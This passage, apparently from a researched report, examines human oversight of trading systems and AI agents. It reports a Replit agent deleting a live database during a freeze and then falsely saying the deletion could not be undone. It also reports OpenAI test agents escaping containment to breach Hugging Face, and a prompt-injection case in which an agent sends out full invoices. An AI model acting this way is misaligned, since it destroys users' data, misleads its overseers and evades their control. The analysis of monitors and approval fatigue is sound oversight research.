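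Nobody could have approved these orders one at a time, since the trades came at about 1,500 a second, but a person could have checked the installation once. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the event. The equivalent for a learning agent is a check each time the company puts a retrained policy into use. These checks would take little work for the ordering agent that Alibaba retrains about every six weeks, and much more for the cooling agent that Luo and colleagues retrained daily.

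An automatic limit would also have helped. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Even a limit of $200 million, a hundred times looser, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required controls like this. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify compliance every year. The rule does not require a person to approve each order.

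In its reviews, Knight had mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Its penalty for breaking the rule was $12 million. According to the SEC's 2013 press release, this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

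### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order system had separate fields for the order's value and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price of the index instead of $7,684.40. One field on the screen showed −58,000,000. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader expected to see that figure. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

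The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 lines visible. Most were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, but some were for hard blocks, which no trader can override. The box offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling through the list. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large UK financial firms, notes that this warning was at the bottom of the list. The warning gave no value for the basket because of the missing data.

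| Control | Who or what acted | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Software | $248bn |
| Dismissible warnings | Trader, who overrode them | None |
| Final confirmation showing about $196bn | Trader, who clicked "OK" | None |
| Rejection on entry to the trading system | Software | $7bn |
| Suspensions during trading | Software | $163bn |
| Cancellation after 14 minutes | Trader | About $25bn |

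By the time of the cancellation, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad European share index had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close, and the firm lost $48 million.

The trader found the mistake while looking at a different system, which tracked the desk's actual market exposure. It should have shown a position of about +$1.1 billion but showed −$800 million and falling. This check worked, unlike the earlier one, because it did not depend on the broken data feed.

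The monitoring teams did not help stop the order. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team did not send an e-mail until about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and it followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire mistaken order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London added the same limit 11 days after the error. The intended trade was about 1.5 per cent of that limit, so the block would not have delayed it.

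Citigroup also had evidence that its warnings were weak. In a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader closed a similar warning box and said that traders often saw such boxes because of problems with market data. An internal audit that year found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. A record full of instant overrides would not have counted as approval under Hsu and colleagues' log test.

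### Three approvers for the Revlon payment

Citibank, another part of Citigroup, did require several people to approve large payments. In August 2020 it was handling loans to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the payment was part of a restructuring of loans that were mostly not due for another three years.

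The bank's software could complete the transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full. To direct the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal account, staff had to change three settings, but they changed only one. One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. All three people believed the one setting was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and the staff expected to send out interest anyway. Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million.

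Extra approvers help most when their mistakes are independent. If each of three people misses 20 per cent of errors independently, all three miss only 0.8 per cent (0.2³). But if a confusing screen misleads all three on one error in ten, about 11 per cent get through (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), and a fourth approver who reads the same screen would hardly reduce that. A better check would have used different information, for example by comparing the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due.

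Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. In 2021 the trial court ruled in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* that they could keep it. The payments had matched the outstanding debt to the penny, and the court found that the lenders had no notice of a mistake when the money arrived. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. That December Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's page on the case.

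### What these failures reveal about controls

Knight lacked a simple human check at the one moment when a person had time to make it. At Citigroup in 2022, hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket before it reached the trading system, but the dismissible warnings had no effect. None of Citibank's three approvers caught the error. On this evidence, a company that runs an RL trading agent should set hard limits on trade size and have people check changes to the agent and its limits.

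However, these records cover only failures. Regulators do not issue an enforcement notice when a trader reads a warning and corrects a typing error, or when a second approver sends back a payment. The records also do not show how many good trades the hard blocks refused.

Hard blocks also need the right settings, and somebody has to keep reviewing them. Citigroup's London limit for a single order was $2 billion, which it cut to $250 million within days of the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had relaxed its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more.

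### Who bore the consequences

| Event | The firm | Its managers | The staff involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Loss of over $460m, $12m penalty, censure and an outside consultant | Chief executive signed a defective certificate, but the SEC's order imposed no personal penalty | No penalty in the order for the technician |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Loss of $48m, fines of £61.6m and an outside review | The fines fell on the firm | The fines fell on the firm |
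| Citibank, 2020 | More than two years of litigation over about $500m | The lawsuit did not concern their conduct | The lawsuit did not concern their conduct |

Knight's chief executive was required to certify that the firm's controls complied with the market access rule, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The duty to certify made clear who had to answer for the controls, but it did not lead anyone to discover that they were inadequate.

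The two UK fines were £27.8 million from the FCA and £33.9 million from the PRA, after discounts of 30 per cent for settling. The regulators treated the trader's typing error as the immediate cause and the firm's weak controls as the breach. The PRA considered these weaknesses more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018. (UK rules also allow regulators to act against senior managers personally.)

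This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility. It is fair to hold the trader responsible for not reading a confirmation that showed $196 billion. But people mistype numbers, and only the firm could decide whether a mistyped number would reach the market. Whether fining the firm gives the next trader a reason to read the warnings depends on how the firm passes the cost on to its staff.

### Why a reviewer may skip the check

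Suppose that 0.1 per cent of an agent's proposed actions are bad, each bad action costs the firm $100,000, and careful review catches 80 per cent of them. One check is then worth

0.001 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $80

to the firm. If checking takes $2 of the reviewer's effort, the firm wants every action checked. But a reviewer who bears 1 per cent of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, gains only $0.80 from checking. A reviewer who cares only about money will approve without looking. To make checking worthwhile, the reviewer would have to bear at least 2.5 per cent of the loss, or $2,500 for each bad action that gets through.

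A more reliable agent gives the reviewer even less incentive to check. If only 0.01 per cent of actions are bad, a check is still worth $8 to the firm, four times what it costs. But the reviewer gains only 8 cents, and would have to bear 25 per cent of the loss before checking was worthwhile for them.

Adding approvers also weakens each one's incentive to check. If two approvers each independently catch 80 per cent of bad actions, only 4 per cent get past both. A third person's check is then worth $3.20 to the firm and about 3 cents to that person. Each approver has a reason to rely on the others, and actions go unchecked if they all do.

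Making the reviewer pay for the whole loss creates the opposite problem, an incentive to refuse good actions. Even after a careful check, about 0.02 per cent of approved actions are bad, so each approval exposes the reviewer to an expected loss of $20, while a refusal carries no such risk. If a good action earns the firm $500 and the reviewer receives none of it, the reviewer does best by refusing everything, and each refusal costs the firm about $480. A reviewer who shared 3 per cent of both gains and losses would have reason to check and to approve, but that share would have to rise as the agent became more reliable.

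Reviewers also care about their reputation, their colleagues and doing the job properly, so many will check even when this calculation predicts that they won't. The prediction is most likely to be right late in a long shift, after a few hundred harmless warnings in a row.

### Should the person or the AI have the final say?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how the choice of decision-maker affects a person's effort. Its model covers AI in general, not only RL agents.

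A firm, an employee and an AI choose among projects whose value nobody knows at first. The firm's favourite project is worth B to the firm, and the employee's favourite is worth less to the firm, αB, where α is between 0 and 1. The employee gets a benefit of b from their own favourite and βb from the firm's. A bad project would hurt both, and doing nothing is worth zero. The AI finds out what every project is worth with probability E, at no cost. The employee finds out with probability e, which also measures their effort, and bears a personal cost that rises with e.

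If the employee has the final say, they choose their own favourite when they have found it and otherwise accept the AI's suggestion. The firm can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI has the final say, it chooses the firm's favourite when it has found it and otherwise accepts the employee's suggestion. The firm can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The employee increases their effort until the cost of a little more equals its benefit. That benefit is (1 − βE)b when the employee decides and (1 − E)b when the AI decides. The second amount is smaller whenever β is below 1, because when the AI decides, the employee's work matters only if the AI has failed to find an answer. Giving the AI the final say therefore makes the employee try less, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Effort also falls as the AI improves, whoever decides.

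For an example, let B and b equal 1, α equal 0.9 and β equal 0.5, and let the cost of effort be e²/2.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer (E) | Effort if the person decides | Value to the firm | Effort if the AI decides | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

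With a mediocre AI, the person should decide. With a very good one, the AI should decide, even though the person then does almost nothing. The firm would do better with no AI at all than with one that finds the answer 30 or 60 per cent of the time, because the loss of human effort outweighs the AI's help. (The working paper's general condition for this type of cost has a ratio upside down. With the cost used here, it would favour the AI for any α and β, so the table uses the payoffs directly.)

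Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a worse AI than it could build. If the AI makes the final decision but human effort still matters, the firm might choose an "unreliable" AI to keep people alert. If a person makes the final decision, the firm might choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the person dislikes enough to work to find something better.

### Objections and later evidence

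The basic model leaves out the kind of failure that hurt Knight and Citigroup. Its AI either finds the right answer or reports that it has none, and never confidently does something disastrous. Suppose we add a one-in-1,000 chance that the AI recommends a project costing the firm 20B. In the last row of the table, this lowers the firm's expected value to 0.889 if the AI decides. If the person decides and maintains an effort of 0.55, the value falls only to 0.891, because the person accepts the AI's suggestion 45 per cent of the time. The better decision-maker is now the person instead of the AI. For operational risk, a rare disaster can therefore matter more than the average quality of decisions, though a hard limit might remove that risk with a smaller loss to the firm than changing who decides.

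The model also omits the cost of the employee's time. Full effort looks attractive in the first row partly because the firm does not pay extra for it. An AI that let one person supervise ten times as much work could be worth having even if each decision became slightly worse.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim about effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether an inattentive human might be better. The question is fair, because a person who is less accurate than the AI does better by following it, as the car-parts merchants would have done on average. Judging applicants' mathematical ability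 from a résumé is also very different from spotting one disastrous order among thousands.

The model is also limited because the firm can choose who decides but cannot pay for effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied payment and found a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that motivating people to oversee an AI can cost more as the AI becomes more reliable.

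*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If a firm pays in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. In the earlier example, a check makes a correct result only 0.08 percentage points more likely, so the firm would have to pay $2,500 per correct action to make $2 of effort worthwhile. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the firm would have to pay $25,000. More elaborate formulas based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Auditing a random sample of ordinary work does not help either, because errors are just as rare in the sample.

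Their proofs assume that pay cannot fall below zero. A firm that could fine its reviewers would avoid the enormous wage bill, but the fine for each missed error would have to grow instead, and reviewers would again refuse everything.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 2 per cent of proposals are planted errors and careful review catches 80 per cent of them, a bonus of just over $125 per catch makes the $2 of effort per proposal worthwhile. This costs the firm about $2 per proposal however reliable the agent is. It also keeps reviewers alert without making the agent worse, so it is better than using an unreliable or antagonistic AI. The bonus turns Hsu and colleagues' test of reviewers into an incentive. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real proposals. On a trading desk, software would also have to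 keep planted orders from reaching the market.

Firms could instead reward checking itself. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding verification that the firm can observe reduces the range of workers who harm quality by delegating too much, though the effect varies with ability. But it is hard to find an observable action that shows a worker has checked carefully. If Citigroup had paid traders to scroll through all 711 warnings, they would probably have learned to scroll quickly without reading them.

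Rewarding overrides has side effects too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for people who departed from an AI's advice. Bonuses aimed at cases where human judgement should help did improve results, but they also made people rely less on the AI where it was clearly better and complete fewer tasks, because the work took more mental effort.

A firm can also divide decisions between people and an AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their study automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases this way.

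That policy depends on the software detecting when it is uncertain. In 2022, Citigroup's order system recorded that it could not calculate the value of the basket, but it put that message at the bottom of a list that the trader could dismiss with one click. If the firm had set the system to stop when a value was missing, it would have held the order until somebody worked out what the basket was worth.

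## Software agents that change live systems

A bank can cap the size of an order because it knows which sizes could ruin it. Coding agents are harder to limit because they can edit programs, change databases and reconfigure servers, and nobody can list in advance every command that would do damage in a particular company. Their vendors therefore rely heavily on asking a person for approval before the agent acts.

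Software agents that change live systems run on language models, which developers now routinely train partly with RL. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then sets it tasks such as fixing a bug and rewards it when the corrected program passes its tests. The model normally isn't updated while customers use the agent, so a customer who refuses to approve an action blocks that action but doesn't train the agent to avoid it in future.

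Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025. Agents have also moved from writing code to running the systems that use it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes an agent's authority by which tools it can use to read information, which it can use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. If a service slows down after an update, an agent might look up recent changes, search the logs and propose undoing the update. Other software would then check the proposal, try it on a small part of the system and reverse it if the service got worse. The review finds fairly strong evidence that agents can read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop.

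### How approval prompts work

Most approval systems sort actions by rule before asking a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that first blocks any action on a "deny" list, then lets through any action on an "allow" list, and asks a person about the rest. A company might deny commands that delete a live database, allow the agent to read files, and require approval before it installs new software. Like Hsu and colleagues, Huang and Zhou grade actions by reversibility, and they also consider how much damage each could do. Coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

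*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users restrict the agent to certain folders or services, and 14 let users write rules for it. Many of those rules are ordinary sentences that only the agent interprets, and Wang and colleagues consider such rules no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

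The researchers also describe approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they click "yes" out of habit. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's work. An "always allow" button reduces the interruptions but also widens the agent's authority, and the researchers found no system with a principled way to narrow it again. A developer who clicks the button during a harmless task on Monday may have forgotten about it by Friday, when the same permission covers something important.

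Wang and colleagues nevertheless rate approval during a task as a strong guarantee of security, because every sensitive action needs a person's consent. Their rating is a judgement of the design, and it holds only if people refuse the dangerous actions.

### The database deletion at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit and posting about the project as he went. No published evidence ties what happened to RL training in particular, so the case concerns language-model agents in general.

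Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have protected the live system. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

Lemkin found on the ninth day that the agent had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware. Dhaka Stream reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned no results.

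When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This is weak evidence about the cause, because language models can produce plausible but false explanations of their conduct. The agent also said, falsely, that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. SaaStr writes that the false answer "nearly" prevented recovery, which implies that the data came back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

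The configuration explains the deletion better than the agent's apology does. SaaStr had assumed that the trial and live versions of the app used different databases, but they shared one. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live resources during a development task. SaaStr also found that it could not enforce a true freeze on Replit's platform.

Lemkin had asked for human approval, but nothing outside the agent blocked commands until he approved them. His eleven warnings had the same weakness as Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which was set on an account but not connected to the order router. No approver saw the command, so the deletion is poor evidence against human approval. It strongly suggests, however, that an instruction to an agent is not a control.

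Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve rollback. He also pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The separation was the more important change, because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions and the user is not watching.

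SaaStr had to deal with the disruption and do the recovery work, and a refund of what Lemkin paid for the tool would not cover either. Replit bears more of the responsibility, because it designed the shared database and could fix it for every customer at once. Lemkin can fairly be held responsible for keeping real company records in an experiment, but hardly for failing to enforce a freeze that the platform didn't support.

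In a later case, the user did let the agent execute changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and a database with years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes. A prompt before the deletion would have given him a chance to catch it, though the setup mistake might have made the prompt look routine.

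### How often people switch approval off

The largest set of measurements comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code and nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. (A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.)

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

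Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruptions partly support that interpretation. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Such interruptions help keep the work on course and may stop one error from leading to another, but they would rarely stop a command that deletes a database within seconds.

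The most experienced users may also have preferred automatic approval from their first week, so the figures do not prove that experience made people more trusting. These were heavy users. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of tool calls by its customers' own agents had a person involved in some way and 80 per cent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. People took part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified the calls itself and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic also could not tell whether many of the actions took place on live systems or in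 tests.

Only 0.8 per cent of the calls in the sample appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, but the low share suggests that a company could require approval for irreversible actions without asking for it very often.

Some figures also seem to link less supervision with better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The model and the product improved during that time, so people may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. Anthropic did not run the same agent on the same tasks with different amounts of supervision.

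Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, because approval prompts make its product slower to use. The study supports the claim about friction, since many users switch the prompts off. But it has no measure of harm, so it cannot show whether users who kept the prompts avoided more accidents.

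### Harm that builds up over several steps

An approval prompt can also fail when the reviewer reads it carefully, because the harm may not be visible in the action itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see that sending it would break the user's instruction.

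Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that assembles this history for the reviewer. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action and the action's combined effect, which in this case is that an attachment containing the full invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that description. The screen gives no verdict, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. Separate software builds the history from what the agent did, not from the agent's own account, a precaution that would have been useful at Replit.

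The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. They do not state that the assignment was random. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed (Hossain and colleagues) | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
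| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw an ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe actions, even though they had nothing else to do and half of all proposals were unsafe. This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that approval provides a strong guarantee.

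Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The effect of organising it by consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences in the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Reviewers were also about five seconds faster with the new screen, a clearer difference, though its interval comes close to zero too.

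The new screen didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions of this kind with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through three or four files.

### Software that blocks the action instead

Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software without people. They ran two agents on tasks that contained malicious instructions, with the same sequence of actions up to the first critical moment. After that, the system approved everything in one setting, and in the other it blocked any action that the monitor flagged or could not assess.

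| Result out of 120 runs (Hossain and colleagues) | Everything approved | Monitor can block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action carried out, first agent | 52 | 6 |
| Harmful action carried out, second agent | 58 | 7 |
| Ordinary task completed, first agent | 104 | 100 |
| Ordinary task completed, second agent | 110 | 106 |

Blocking prevented almost 90% of the harmful actions and reduced the share of work completed by about 3 percentage points. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. Few studies have measured the same agent with and without a required approval, but the approver in this one was software. Both agents ran on small language models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the ones companies now use.

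Another test shows why reviewing single calls is not enough. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. A person who sees one call at a time has much the same disadvantage.

The monitor needs complete records and a clear instruction to check them against. With some records missing, it detected 51 of the 80, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks because the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess. A company with poorly connected systems would probably see results closer to these. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person to judge, with a note of what is missing.

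### The price of a prompt when bad actions are rare

Half of the proposals in the experiment were unsafe, but the share should be far smaller on a working system. Suppose it is one in 1,000, reviewers behave as they did in the experiment, and average review times are close to the medians. With the short description, reviewers would spend 4.5 hours on 1,000 proposals, refuse 83 safe actions and have a 45 per cent chance of stopping the unsafe one. With the consequence screen, they would spend 9.2 hours, refuse 142 safe actions and have a 76 per cent chance of stopping it.

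If the reviewer's time costs £30 an hour and each refused safe action costs £1, the short prompt is worth using when the unsafe action would cost more than about £490. Upgrading to the consequence screen is worth the extra time and refusals if the unsafe action would cost more than about £650. Losing a customer database would cost far more than either amount, but a badly named file would cost less than both. Reviewers would probably catch fewer unsafe actions than these calculations assume, because people who have approved 900 harmless actions in a row are likely to be less attentive than volunteers in a 20-minute study. They might also refuse fewer safe actions.

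Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would raise eight prompts in 1,000 calls. Reading them on the consequence screen would take less than five minutes, and they would be few enough for people to take seriously.

This kind of selective approval has two weaknesses. An action's reversibility depends on the system around it, so deleting a database is reversible only if a backup exists and someone knows how to restore it. Harm can also build up through steps that each look minor. In the invoice example, copying rows into a file is easy to undo, and an e-mail to an approved auditor might count as routine under a rule based only on the last step. Huang and Zhou recommend adding limits outside the agent, such as a spending cap and restrictions on files and network access, because actions that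 are safe individually can cause damage together.

A 20-minute experiment cannot show how reviewers would perform after months of this work. Hossain and colleagues caution that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently from the volunteers in their study. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a company's live systems to agents with or without human approval and then counted the failures.

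### OpenAI's agents and the duty to supervise a test

Lemkin chose to use Replit's agent, but agents can also harm people who never agreed to deal with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

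OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had it under control and the FBI knew of it, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Stopping the agents depended on OpenAI's monitoring, because people could hardly have approved every action. Xinhua reports that about 700 agents were involved. If each had taken one action a minute for 60 hours, reviewers would have faced about 2.5 million decisions.

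Officials began asking questions within weeks. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states wanted an explanation. Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California then opened a formal investigation and later served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

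On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI that nobody could have anticipated.

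The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint states that the company has since acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

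OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its models had got past controls meant to isolate them, but it has not accepted the accusation. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, and said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or services. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its continuing cooperation with the attorney general.

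If other laboratories all take similar precautions and still lose control of agents, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if every laboratory already knew of the problem, it is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it. It would be more useful to compare OpenAI's precautions with those of companies that ran similar tests without harming anyone.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. In Bovens's terms, California is the forum and OpenAI is the actor that must inform it. OpenAI describes its effort as extensive and transparent. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the state is right, it cannot yet tell who made the decisions that mattered, for example who approved the test environment and who was supposed to be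 watching the agents. The state has sued the organisations, and a judgment against them would not necessarily identify those people.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices under laws against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

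None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. Restitution returns money or property that a defendant improperly obtained, and Hugging Face's costs were mostly for dealing with the intrusion. It might have to bring its own claim to recover them.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December 2026, no ruling, and no formal answer from OpenAI, appeared to have been published, so the allegations about its oversight remained unproven.

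## Vehicles with and without a responsible driver

The law on vehicles has developed further than California's case against OpenAI. Prosecutors, jurors and legislators have had to decide who is responsible when software drives, both with a person supervising and with nobody at the wheel.

Driving systems like those in these cases combine several methods and are not simply RL agents. One part detects and classifies objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the vehicle's path. Engineers may train some parts on data and write others by hand. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how well RL performs, but a good deal about what happens when a company relies on a person to catch its software's mistakes.

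### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

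| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other" and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
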